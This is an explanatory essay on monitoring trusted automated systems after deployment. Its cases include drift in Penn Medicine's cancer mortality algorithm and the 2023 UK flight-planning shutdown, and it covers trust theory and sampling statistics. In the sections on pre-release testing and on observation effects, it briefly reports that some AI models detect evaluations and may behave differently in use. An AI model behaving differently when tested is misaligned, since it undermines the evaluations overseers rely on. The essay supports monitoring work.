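# Monitoring Trusted Automated Systems After Deployment, and Who Does It

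## What counts as a trusted automated system, and why can it still go wrong?

Post-deployment monitoring means repeatedly measuring an automated system after it enters real use. Hospitals monitor software that predicts which patients will become seriously ill, and technology companies monitor the AI products they sell. Monitoring tends to lapse when a system has worked well for years, because the people who rely on it see little reason to check each result, even though its surroundings, software and users keep changing. Research on monitoring covers what to measure, how often to measure it, and who should do the work and pay for it.

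One well-documented case is Conversation Connect, an algorithm that the University of Pennsylvania Health System (Penn Medicine) has used since January 2019 to estimate each cancer outpatient's risk of dying within 180 days. If the estimate is 10% or more, the software prompts the oncologist to consider talking with the patient about treatment preferences and the end of life. The algorithm had done well in a trial on new patients. Given one patient who died within 180 days and one who did not, it assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 89% of the time.

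In *Performance Drift in a Mortality Prediction Algorithm during the SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic*, Parikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022) analyzed 237,336 appointments from 2019 and 2020. Before the pandemic, the algorithm flagged 58.8% of the patients who died within 180 days. Between June and December 2020, it flagged 42.3%. Those figures use each patient's first appointment in the period. With a randomly chosen appointment, the fall was smaller, from 71.5% to 59.8%.

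The likely cause was that patients stayed at home. The share of appointments with no preceding laboratory test rose from 17.7% to 24.1%, and video or telephone visits went from almost none to about a quarter. The algorithm used laboratory values, and in the later period its average risk estimate was 1.5% for patients without a recent test and 14.0% for those with one. Some of that gap surely reflects real differences in risk, since healthier patients need fewer tests. But overall death rates had barely changed, and a very sick patient who had skipped a blood test could look like a healthy one in the data. Parikh and colleagues say only that the missing tests and remote visits may have contributed, and they studied a single institution.

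Accounts of the size of the drop differ. Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, a KFF Health News story, put it at 7 percentage points and said the problem was found during a routine technical checkup. The closest figure in the 2022 preprint is for the share of all appointments flagged as high-risk, which fell by 6.8 points, from 35.0% to 28.2%. The share of deaths flagged in advance, which is what matters to a patient who needed the conversation, fell by 16.5 points. Parikh told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion that might have spared someone pointless chemotherapy.

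The journal version, *Performance drift in a mortality prediction algorithm among patients with cancer* (2022), also reports in its summary that two standard measures did not decline markedly: discrimination (whether patients who die get higher scores than patients who live) and calibration (whether predicted death rates match actual ones). A hospital that monitored only those two would probably have seen nothing alarming.

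### The terms

An automated system is a machine or piece of software that turns inputs into a prediction, decision or action without a person working out each result. It becomes a trusted system once its good record has led people to rely on it without checking each result. That record need not be close to perfect. Conversation Connect, for example, failed to flag about four in ten of the patients who died, even before the pandemic.

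The developer (the "provider" in EU law) builds or supplies the system, and the deployer uses it in its own work. Penn was more or less both, because it trained the algorithm on its own patients' records. Usually they are separate organisations, and each knows things the other doesn't. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites the complaint that developers cannot tell how customers use their models unless a deployer keeps track and passes the information back.

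NIST defines monitoring broadly, as any kind of measurement, continuous or not, taken once a system is at least partly in operation. In practice, monitoring is useful because it repeats measurements, since a single measurement cannot reveal a decline. Repetition also distinguishes monitoring from three related activities.

Pre-release testing happens before anyone depends on the system, mostly under controlled conditions, so it can miss problems that appear in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography software. On 115,973 stored mammograms from British screening services, the software found a larger share of cancers than the first human reader did (54.1% against 43.7%). But when it was run live at 12 sites, without affecting care, the incoming images differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers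 had to reset its decision threshold. Rao and colleagues point out that generative AI is harder to test because the same input can produce different outputs, and because some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use.

An audit is a limited examination of whether a system met set criteria at the time. Audits can be slow. Nigam Shah, Stanford Health Care's chief data scientist, told KFF Health News that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work.

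Incident reporting starts when someone notices that something has gone wrong and tells someone else. NIST reasonably counts incident tracking as a form of monitoring, but participants in its workshops complained that news coverage heavily influences which incidents people track. Routine monitoring and review for cause differ in what triggers them. Routine monitoring runs on a schedule or by sampling, whether or not anyone suspects a fault, while review for cause begins with an incident, a complaint or a suspicion. The Penn study looks closer to review for cause, although the press account described a routine checkup. The researchers worked retrospectively, and they chose their main measure because they already expected the pandemic to have pushed the scores too low.

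### How a proven system fails later

Penn's algorithm performed worse because of drift, a change in a system's inputs or surroundings that can harm its performance even when nobody changes the algorithm. Drift can be sudden, as it was at Penn, or slow. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* followed a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses across the country, and separated the years before the pandemic from the shock of the pandemic. According to an interview about the study published by HMP Global Learning Network, the share of high-risk flags that proved right fell by 4% over five years, which meant about 18,000 additional false alarms by 2021. This error ran in the opposite direction from Penn's. Deployers cannot assume which way a drifting system will err, so methods for detecting drift have to allow for both missed cases and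 false alarms.

A software update can also make a trusted system go wrong, even when it leaves the core model unchanged. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic traced a run of complaints about its coding assistant, Claude Code, to three separate changes in its products (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*). The service that outside programmers use to reach the same models was unaffected. Willison (2026), in a blog note with the same title, singled out one of the three changes. Engineers had meant to clear the model's old reasoning once, when a user came back to a session after more than an hour away. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made the assistant forgetful and repetitive, and users noticed before the company had an explanation.

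A system's track record applies only to the version that produced it, although updates are often improvements. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes regular updates to mammography software that regulators have already cleared, and cites a comparison of two successive versions in which the newer one detected more cancers than human readers did.

A trusted system can also go wrong when equipment connected to it changes. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) tested a breast-screening algorithm on images from before and after a software upgrade to the X-ray equipment in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*. After the upgrade, the proportion of women the algorithm would have called back for further tests roughly tripled, and it needed a separate threshold for each version of the equipment's software.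 Smaller differences may also matter. A team led by William Lotter examined seven features of how technicians take a mammogram, including machine version and compression force, in *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025). AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that such settings affected both the software and the human readers. Changes to record-keeping systems can cause problems too. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) note in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* that predictions of death suddenly got worse when the hospital behind a widely used critical-care dataset changed its electronic records in 2008.

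There is less evidence about new groups of users. Participants in the NIST workshops said that developers and deployers often do not know who is using a system, and that the stakes depend on whether the users are, say, children, doctors or people in elder care. The worry is sensible, but the participants gave no measured example of such a failure. A chatbot that a company had tested on office staff might give the same answers to a twelve-year-old, just as accurately but with quite different effects.

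Using a system for a new purpose raises a similar problem. Suppose a hospital used Penn's scores, which are meant to prompt a conversation, to decide who should receive an expensive treatment. A false alarm that previously took up some of an oncologist's time would now deny a patient the treatment, and the algorithm's past performance would not show whether that was acceptable. In a much more serious example from the NIST workshops, outsiders can retrain a released model and use it to generate child sexual abuse material. One participant said that many organisations do not monitor for this.

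That leaves the rare case that the record never contained. On 28 August 2023 the software that prepares flight plans for British air traffic controllers shut down on one of the busiest days of the year. By the account of its operator, NATS, it had processed more than 15 million flight plans since September 2018 without causing a delay. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what happened:

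1. A valid plan arrived for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A European agency had, as usual, added extra waypoints (named positions along the route).
2. The software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were among the added waypoints and did not appear in the airline's original plan.
3. The next candidate was Deauville in France, code DVL. The original plan did contain a DVL, but that one was Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
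4. The flight therefore appeared to leave UK airspace before entering it. The software stopped, as its designers had intended, so as not to send corrupt data to controllers.
5. The backup system took over, received the same plan and stopped in the same way. The whole sequence lasted about 20 seconds.

Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 or so at busy times. The disruption did not directly cause any safety incidents, but it affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS calculated that six attributes of the plan had to coincide for the failure to happen.

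In July 2024 the panel added an appendix that made the failure look less like bad luck than its first account had. New tests by NATS had shown that the original 2018 software contained a check that would have set aside the plan that caused the failure for manual handling and continued processing the rest. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, had substantially rewritten the program in 2021 to accommodate a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had not known the check existed and held that inspecting the supplier's code was outside its responsibilities. The regulator had not audited the change because it thought a significant safety risk unlikely.

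So a good part of those 15 million flight plans had gone through a program that was no longer running. Monitoring the live system would not have helped much either, because NATS technicians were doing that as usual that morning and saw no sign of trouble. Nobody was assigned to run the old and new versions side by side on deliberately broken flight plans, which might have exposed the gap.

### What there is to monitor

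Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops and 87 papers to sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
- **Operational:** does its infrastructure deliver a consistent service?
- **Human factors:** are its outputs clear and of high quality for the people who use it?
- **Security:** where is it open to attack or misuse?
- **Compliance:** does it meet the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
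- **Large-scale impacts:** do its wider effects help people to flourish?

NIST acknowledges that the categories overlap. Penn's missed patients were a functionality failure. The flight-planning shutdown began as a functionality failure and within seconds became an operational failure as well. The six categories also receive uneven attention. Workshop participants discussed human factors more than the published literature does, and security less.

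### Before the decision or after it

People who oversee an automated system differ in when they can act. In legal scholarship on the EU's AI Act, a "first-degree" overseer is someone whose judgement can change a decision before it takes effect, such as a doctor weighing a suggested diagnosis or a judge reading a risk score before ruling on bail. "Second-degree" overseers audit, review or hear appeals afterwards. They can reverse or correct a decision but had no part in making it.

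Full automation removes the first-degree overseer from individual cases. When a bank's software blocks a card payment, no employee considers that payment first. Somebody chose earlier how suspicious a payment must look to be blocked, and a person can judge this one only if the customer complains or a reviewer examines the logs. It is debatable whether the developer who sets such a threshold counts as a first-degree overseer, since the choice shapes every later decision without anyone looking at the individual payments.

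An assigned monitor is the named person or unit whose job includes checking the system and acting on the findings. Monitors mostly do second-degree work, but deployers sometimes rely on a professional at the point of decision instead. At Penn, the oncologists were first-degree overseers who could ignore any prompt they thought mistaken, but they received no prompt for the patients the algorithm missed. Finding those patients required someone who could compare months of scores with the deaths that followed.

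## Does checking a system mean distrusting it?

People often take checking as a sign of distrust, and some philosophers' definitions of trust imply that it is. If they are right, a hospital that assigns someone to compare an algorithm's scores with later patient deaths has partly stopped trusting the algorithm. But most of their arguments are about trust between people, and only some apply to machines.

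### Trust as checking less

The idea that monitoring conflicts with trust goes back at least to the 1980s. The philosopher Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people means leaving them some discretion, which makes us somewhat vulnerable to them. The economist Partha Dasgupta wrote in 1988 that trust matters before one can monitor what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* draws on both and suggests that the more someone monitors and constrains another person, the less they trust that person, though perhaps only past a certain threshold.

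Baier also called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home after work and then secretly follows the friend's car. By the end of the journey, the trust seems to be gone. The usual explanation is that trusting involves staying exposed to a risk, and following the friend is an attempt to remove that risk. A quick check presumably does no harm, but philosophers have found it hard to say how much monitoring is too much.

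Perret, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. Earlier game theorists had mostly measured trust by how much players cooperate, which makes it hard to ask whether trust leads to cooperation. Perret and colleagues measured it by how much players cut back on checking. Two players meet repeatedly, and each cooperates or defects in every round. Finding out what the other player did takes time and effort, which the model represents as a cost, ε. For instance, an online buyer may need a while to work out whether a seller has sent a fake.

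A player using the well-known strategy tit-for-tat copies the partner's previous move, and so pays ε in every round. A "trust-based" cooperator does the following instead:

1. It starts with tit-for-tat and checks every round.
2. Once the partner's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by a set threshold, θ, it cooperates without looking in most rounds and checks with probability p.
3. If a check reveals a defection, it goes back to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game.

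Suppose a game lasts 50 rounds, θ is 10 and p is 0.1. With a partner who always cooperates, tit-for-tat pays for 50 checks. The trust-based player pays for about 14: ten at the start and roughly one in ten of the remaining 40. The saving creates an opening for a partner who behaves well for ten rounds and then defects for good. In a game of r rounds, the average number of rounds in which that partner profits is

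(1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ)) / p

which here comes to just under ten. Checking twice as often cuts it to about five. With no checks at all, the partner would profit in all 40.

What Perret and colleagues call trust still includes random checks throughout the game. These checks are much more like routine monitoring than like following a friend's car.

In their calculations for a population whose members copy successful strategies, the trust-based strategy helped cooperation most where the temptation to defect was strong and least in games where players mainly need to coordinate. When players sometimes defected by accident, it helped in every type of game, because a player who isn't checking the other's moves doesn't retaliate for a slip.

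Overlooking a person's slip can prevent a quarrel, but when a hospital overlooks a medical algorithm's slip, there is no quarrel to prevent, and a patient may have missed a conversation about the end of life. As with people, though, checking an algorithm takes time, and a good record is a fair reason for staff to do it less often.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that the question of distrust hardly arises with an algorithm, because nobody can trust one. For Baier, trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. A person whose alarm clock fails may be annoyed but has no reason to feel betrayed. Karen Jones holds that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, though she allows that an agent could be artificial.

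Paul Faulkner is more permissive. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he separates "affective" trust, which involves expecting something of a person and can end in betrayal, from "predictive" trust, which is reliance plus a belief that things will turn out as needed. Trust in an automated system is predictive. Checking the system doesn't damage a relationship, as following a friend's car would, because there is none. Checking also provides the evidence that a prediction needs.

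Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, nevertheless apply the reduced-monitoring definition to medical software. They define full, or "paradigmatic", trust as believing that the system is trustworthy and relying on it with little or no monitoring. They describe four doctors who combine these differently. A well-trained doctor has used the system many times, knows its typical errors, has discussed it with the engineers and now rarely checks it. A careful doctor thinks the system does what it promises as long as someone supervises it, and so keeps checking. An enthusiast rarely checks, because colleagues praise the system or because it is pleasant to use. A sceptic who started the job a few days ago checks often.

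On this definition, only the well-trained doctor has full trust with good grounds. But her grounds are past checks, which go out of date. An oncologist at Penn had good reason to rely on the mortality algorithm in 2019 but less reason by late 2020, and she had little chance of noticing the change from her own appointments. A well-trained doctor can therefore become an enthusiast without changing anything she does. To prevent that, someone has to keep her grounds up to date. If an assigned monitor does this, she can keep relying on the system with good reason, without checking each result herself.

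### When checking supports trust

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, accept part of the reduced-monitoring view. They agree that control works against strict trust, which is confidence in another agent's own willingness and competence. But they argue that strict trust is only one component of the overall trust a person needs before relying on someone, and that controls and guarantees can make up for a lack of it. Depending on the circumstances, control can increase strict trust by making the agent more willing or effective, or it can make the agent less reliable. Anyone who relies on a controlled agent also has to trust the controller.

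Couples therapy is a case where checking seems to restore trust. After an affair, therapists often support a period in which the unfaithful partner gives the other free access to phone and computer, because promises are no longer convincing. They also advise a time limit and a gradual reduction, since permanent surveillance would keep the couple from moving past the affair. A partner with no trust left would probably have ended the relationship, so for a while the couple has some trust and a lot of checking. A defender of the reduced-monitoring view could reply that trust returns only as the checking stops, but that seems to overlook the trust present from the start.

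An organization may have reason to check people or systems that have done nothing wrong. An intelligence agency, for example, might have an experienced officer shadow every new recruit, even those with excellent records, because a mistake could cost lives and a record alone doesn't provide enough evidence. Many trusted automated systems are in a similar position. But while the agency can stop shadowing a recruit who proves capable, a software update can change a proven system so much that it is almost like a new recruit.

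The case for monitoring may be stronger for institutions than for couples or friends. *Monitoring and Institutional Trust Repair* (2026) defends monitoring as a way to rebuild trust in institutions that have abused their power, based on the differences between trusting an institution and trusting a person. That seems right for organisations that use automated systems. A patient who reads that a hospital checks its software every month is unlikely to think worse of the hospital.

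### Deterring and correcting

A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance and still trust the teenager. Following in a second car is different, because it is meant to stop things from going badly, whereas insurance limits the damage if they do.

Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly distinguish two kinds of control. "Pushing or influencing" control aims to prevent violations and mistakes, while "safety, correction, or adjustment" control begins after a violation or mistake and aims to stop it from causing failure or damage. A shop owner uses the first kind by putting a visible camera above the till, and the second by counting the cash every evening, which reveals errors while there is still time to correct them. The two kinds overlap, since a cashier who knows about the evening count may take more care with the change.

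The algorithm in a program like Penn's produces the same score from the same data whether or not anyone will look at it later, so checks can't deter errors. Both routine monitoring and review for cause, such as a review that follows a complaint, can only help correct them.

Checking people's work is not the same as distrusting them. When a hospital announces that it will inspect a random tenth of its analysts' reports each month, it is doing routine monitoring, and much of the purpose is deterrence. The British inquiry into the 2023 flight-planning shutdown was a review for cause, but most of the value of its reconstruction came from showing what needed correcting, which would have been useful even if nobody deserved blame.

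The distinction between checking to correct and checking to deter concerns the purpose of a check, not what triggers it, so it doesn't separate routine monitoring from review for cause. It is more useful for judging how much distrust a check involves. Someone who checks to correct needs to believe only that things can go wrong, which is true of every system and every person. Checking to deter requires a belief that the other party might misbehave or slack off if left alone, though that belief need not be about anyone in particular.

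### Distrust aimed at the overseers

Institutionalised distrust means having rules that guard against error or abuse by any office-holder, so that others can reasonably trust the institution. The criminologist John Braithwaite gave the jury as an example in 1998. Seating twelve jurors instead of one protects a court in case some are corruptible, without accusing any of them.

In 2000, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka extended the idea to democracy as a whole, describing what he called the paradox of democracy. Democracies hold regular elections, divide power between institutions and let citizens go to court, all of which assume that officials may behave badly. Sztompka argued that these arrangements let citizens trust officials, because they act as a kind of insurance for people who are ready to take that risk.

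Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied the idea to the people who oversee AI, having first sorted them into the first-degree and second-degree overseers described earlier. He worries that overseers may lack the necessary skill, or have the wrong incentives. They may be bored or short of time, and an auditor who hopes for repeat business may go easy on a client. Laux condenses Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six:

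- Justification: an organisation should be able to explain why it uses the system and to show, preferably with experimental evidence, that its human overseers do their job well.
- Periodical mandates: auditors should rotate, so that they do not become too close to the developers they audit.
- Collective decisions: several people should decide together, so that one person with bad motives cannot settle the matter alone.
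- Limited competence of institutions: "competence" here means official power, and no single oversight body should be able to monopolise decisions.
- Justiciability and accountability: people whom a decision harms should be able to complain, appeal or claim damages, including when the oversight itself failed.
- Transparency: the public should know whether a human is really involved, whether the overseers themselves use AI, and how well they perform.

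The principles can conflict. For example, when auditors rotate out, they take their experience with them. Groups can also amplify their members' mistakes rather than cancel them out. Laux points out that the draft EU AI Act required two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. He doubts that this makes the identifications more accurate, because two people are almost always too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and he suggests adding a third. He thinks the six principles help more reliably with bad incentives than with a lack of skill. He derives them from democratic theory and proposes them mainly for public bodies, so a hospital or bank that adopted them would still need to find out whether they work there.

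Laux shifts the target of distrust to the abilities and motives of human overseers. A hospital can have good evidence that its mortality algorithm works and still make sure that a careless analyst cannot skip the monthly check unnoticed. Without suspecting the first analyst of anything, it could have a second analyst redo the figures for one month each year, chosen without warning, and publish both sets. The second analyst could be careless too, and adding a third would only postpone the problem. Constitutions usually deal with this by having office-holders check one another.

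Ferrario and Loi come to a related conclusion from the patient's side. Patients rarely deal with medical software directly, so they trust the AI and the doctor who uses it as a pair. For the pair to deserve that trust, the doctor must not trust the AI completely. By the same reasoning, they doubt the common claim that explanations of the software's outputs give doctors grounds for trusting it. In their view, an explanation mainly helps a doctor judge whether a suspicious output is an error. Judging this is a form of monitoring, so explanations do not justify checking less, but they can make the pair more reliable.

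### Routine monitoring and review for cause compared

Routine monitoring and review for cause can involve the same staff, records and even calculations, but they differ in the following ways.

| | Routine monitoring | Review for cause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date in the calendar or a sampling rule | An incident, a complaint or a suspicion |
| Choice of cases | All cases, or a random sample | The suspect cases and others like them |
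| Burden of proof | Nobody needs a reason to look, and the system stays in use unless the results cross an agreed limit | Someone needs a reason to start; after that, the developer or deployer may have to show that the system is fit for use |
| What a clean result means | Performance stayed within limits for that period and that mix of cases | The evidence did not support this particular suspicion; overall performance remains unknown |
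| What a finding leads to | A repeat measurement, an adjustment, tighter checking or a review for cause | An explanation, then a repair, a restriction or withdrawal, and sometimes a penalty |

Organisations probably differ most in where they place the burden of proof. Some will suspend a system as soon as a serious complaint arrives, while others will keep it running until someone proves a fault.

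To see the difference, suppose a hospital uses a tool like Penn's and has decided that it should flag at least half of the patients who die within 180 days. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

Under routine monitoring, each month an analyst reviews every patient who had an appointment seven months earlier, because by then the 180 days have passed. Of this month's 2,000 patients, 80 died within that period, and the tool had flagged 44 of those 80, or 55%. That is above the minimum, so the analyst records the figure and the tool stays in use, without anyone having suspected a fault or needing to defend anything.

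The following week, an oncologist complains that three of her patients died without any prompt from the tool, which starts a review for cause. The reviewer checks their records and finds that none of them had had a recent blood test. She then goes back to the 80 deaths and finds 20 patients without a recent test. The tool had flagged 4 of those 20 and 40 of the other 60.

Both results are correct. The tool flagged 55% of all the patients who died, but only 20% of those without a recent test. The analyst missed the problem because most of the patients who died had been tested, and the good results for them kept the average up. The reviewer's 20% would be a very poor estimate of the tool's overall performance, because she chose those cases based on what had gone wrong in the first three. The hospital might now ask doctors to assess untested patients without the tool's help. It would also make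 sense for the analyst to report the two groups separately, so that the next problem of this kind shows up without anyone having to complain.

The hospital was lucky to learn of this fault from a complaint, since doctors seldom notice when a prompt fails to appear. If the overall figure had fallen to 42%, as it did at Penn, the analyst's routine check would have given the hospital a reason for a review even if every oncologist had been satisfied.

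The doctors relied on the tool all month, so the routine check involved no distrust of it. The complaint then gave the hospital a reason to rely on it less, at least for untested patients. The reviewer could find a serious fault in the tool without blaming the people who built or ran it.

### What watching does to people

Even a check that accuses nobody can have side effects on the people involved. *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld, describes an experiment in which one participant (the agent) chose how much to do for another (the principal) at the agent's own expense. The principal could first set a minimum or leave the choice free. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. When asked how the minimum felt, most of those who did less described it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose.

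This differs from monitoring, because the principals restricted what the agents could do but did not watch them. *How Monitoring Influences Trust* reports experiments that did involve observation. Participants played repeated trust games, in which one player (the trustor) takes a risk on another (the trustee), who can honour or exploit that trust. Trustees complied when they knew in advance that the trustor would monitor them, and took advantage when they knew the trustor would not. Trustors did not anticipate this. They took good behaviour under observation as a sign of good character, and then trusted the same people when they could not watch them.

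Those results suggest that people who monitor others should announce that checks will happen but not which cases they will check. Supervisors in most call centres hear only a small fraction of the calls. If operators knew which ones, the supervisors would learn very little about the rest.

Observation can also spoil the information a monitor needs. Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* revives an argument from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's 2002 Reith Lectures. People who know everything they write will become public may "massage the truth", and employers may write references so bland that nobody can learn anything from them.

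None of this applies to a fixed program like Penn's algorithm. Checking it every hour would waste hospital staff time but wouldn't make its predictions any worse. Some AI systems, however, behave differently when they detect a test. Their good results under observation, like those of the trustees in the experiments, are therefore weaker evidence of how they behave the rest of the time.

But developers and operators can react to monitoring as the participants did. A developer who knows which figures a customer inspects each quarter can concentrate on those and neglect the others. An oncologist whose manager counts every prompt she ignores may start to follow them all, including the mistaken ones, and the hospital would then lose the judgement it was relying on. A technician who expects blame may write an incident report as bland as O'Neill's references. These are extrapolations from laboratory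 games and a philosophical argument, and staff with professional pride and long-standing colleagues may react less strongly than strangers in an experiment.

Trust can also improve people, but leaving an algorithm unchecked does not make it more accurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes "therapeutic" trust, as when parents leave a teenager in charge of the house hoping that this will make the teenager more responsible. Managers sometimes treat new staff the same way, and checking them heavily could defeat the purpose.

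A deployer can probably avoid much of the loss of effort that checking can cause. If people work less hard because they feel singled out for distrust, a rule that applies to everyone in a role should do less harm than a manager's decision to check one person. Measuring the system instead of the staff, wherever that is enough, also helps. For example, an analyst can compare scores with later deaths without knowing what any particular oncologist did with a prompt.

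## How much checking does a proven system still need?

A hospital that has checked 3,000 of an algorithm's outputs and found no errors might reasonably want to check fewer from now on. How many fewer depends partly on what those checks ruled out, which is less than it might seem.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails on a share r of its outputs. A randomly chosen output is then correct with probability 1 − r, and n independent checks all come out clean with probability (1 − r)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of r at which that probability drops to 5%:

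(1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives r ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well once n is above about 30.

For the hospital, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. An algorithm that makes 1,000 errors in every million uses would still have about a one in 20 chance of passing 3,000 checks without a fault. The hospital's algorithm may fail far less often, but the checks alone cannot show that. Showing in this way that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million clean checks. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

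A system can still fail after a very long record of success. The British flight-planning software had processed more than 15 million plans over five years before it shut down. By the rule of three, that record puts its failure rate below one in five million plans. At roughly three million plans a year, this allows for up to 0.6 shutdowns a year, or one every 20 months, so the shutdown, though a shock, was consistent with the record.

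That record at least tracked shutdowns, which are impossible to miss. Most errors are harder to notice, and a reviewer may overlook one or may not yet know the correct answer. If a check catches a fault with probability s, the bound becomes 3/(ns), so reviewers who catch half of the faults would need 6,000 clean checks to support the hospital's 0.1%.

The checks also have to be independent, but failures in the field often cluster. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reanalysed 479 "disengagements", occasions when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, which four companies reported in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would have if the events had been independent, and Pony AI's about three times as much. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to be falling slowly if the events were assumed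 to be independent, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they could not distinguish the trend from no change. Because failures cluster, 3,000 checks from one quiet week are weaker evidence than 3,000 spread over a year.

### When the record stops counting

The rule of three assumes a fixed failure rate. If someone replaces the model or the patients change, the system has a new failure rate that no one has checked. Pan and colleagues therefore treat evidence of reliability as something that expires. They want developers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow, and to retest the parts it affects.

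A small update is usually no reason to discard a system's whole record. If the new version shares nearly all of its code with the old one, the old results are some guide to how it will behave. But it is hard to know which parts an update affects. The 2021 rewrite of the flight-planning software, for instance, lost the check that would have prevented the shutdown. If the new version had been running for about two years, its own clean record was still compatible with one or two shutdowns a year.

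Some systems also change without anyone making a new decision to change them. In *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021) reviewed 41 papers on evaluating medical AI and warned that such systems may update themselves after their initial review or trial. They therefore added a final phase of evaluation, monitoring after a system reaches the market. They cite an eight-stage process for clinical software from 1975 that already ended with a release accompanied by plans for maintenance and updating.

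The record can become out of date even when the software stays the same, as it did for Penn's mortality algorithm during the pandemic. So the bound needs a date and a version number, and someone has to keep updating it with new checks.

### What sparse sampling costs

Few organisations can afford to check everything for ever, so they sample. Suppose reviewers check a random share p of outputs, and each check catches a fault with probability s. Any given faulty output then has a probability of ps of being the one that gives the problem away. On average, the system produces

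1/(ps)

faulty outputs by the time of the first detection, counting the detected one. With perfect checks (s = 1), a 2% sample finds the fault at about the 50th faulty output, and a 0.2% sample at about the 500th. Neither the volume of work nor the fault rate affects those numbers. They affect only how long the wait is.

Take a system that produces 10,000 outputs a day and develops a fault that spoils 0.1% of them, or ten a day:

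| Share checked | Checks a day | Faulty outputs by first detection (average) | Days to first detection (average) | Days needed for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 50 | 5 | 15 |
| 0.2% | 20 | 500 | 50 | 150 |

If reviewers catch only half of the faults they look at, every figure in the last three columns doubles.

The reviewers do about 1,000 checks before they find the fault, whether they do 200 a day for five days or 20 a day for 50. Sparse sampling saves money during the months when there is no fault, but faults take longer to find when they do occur.

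Checking a fixed percentage of outputs can also be too little for a small organisation. If a clinic's system produces 20 outputs a day with the same fault rate, it would produce one faulty output every 50 days on average. A 2% sample would take nearly seven years, on average, to catch one. For a clinic that small, it probably makes sense to check everything.

How large should p be? One way to decide is to balance the cost of checking against the cost of the faults that slip through. Let V be the number of outputs a day, c the cost of one check, h the harm from one faulty output, and λ the average number of new faults that start each day. If each fault lasts until its first detection and someone then fixes it at once, the average cost per day is

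cpV + λh/(ps)

which is lowest when

p = √(λh / (cVs))

In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 outputs a day and develops one new fault a year. Each faulty output does $200 of harm, and checks are perfect and cost $2 each. The best share of outputs to check is then about 0.5%, or some 52 a day. If each faulty output did $20,000 of harm instead, the best share would be about 5%.

Under the formula, the frequency of checks varies with the square root of the rate at which new faults start, so checks fall more slowly than faults do. If a hospital concludes from a system's good record that new faults start a quarter as often as it had assumed, it would check half as often. It would stop checking only if faults were impossible or harmless.

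λ is hard to estimate because a system that has never failed offers little evidence of how often it will. By the same rule of three, five years without a fault are compatible with a rate as high as 0.6 new faults a year. An average value for h can also mislead. Pan and colleagues measure risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, but they add that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answering questions) are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Random sampling will rarely find the catastrophic ones, so Pan and colleagues recommend deliberate tests under conditions that make failure more likely, such as corrupted inputs or broken tools.

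### Factory rules that reward a good record

Factories met the same problem long before software did. In 1943 Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a sampling plan for goods that come off a production line continuously:

1. Inspect every item until i items in a row are free of defects.
2. From then on, inspect only a random fraction, f.
3. After finding a defect, go back to inspecting every item.

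The plan adjusts the amount of inspection without anyone having to notice that quality has changed. If the line produces defective items at a rate d, inspectors end up checking an average share of

f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − d)^i)

With i = 100 and f = 10%, inspectors check about 11% of the items when one in 1,000 is defective, 23% when one in 100 is, and 95% when one in 20 is. If they catch and replace every defective item they inspect, on average no more than about 1.1% of the goods leaving the factory will be defective, whatever the line's defect rate.

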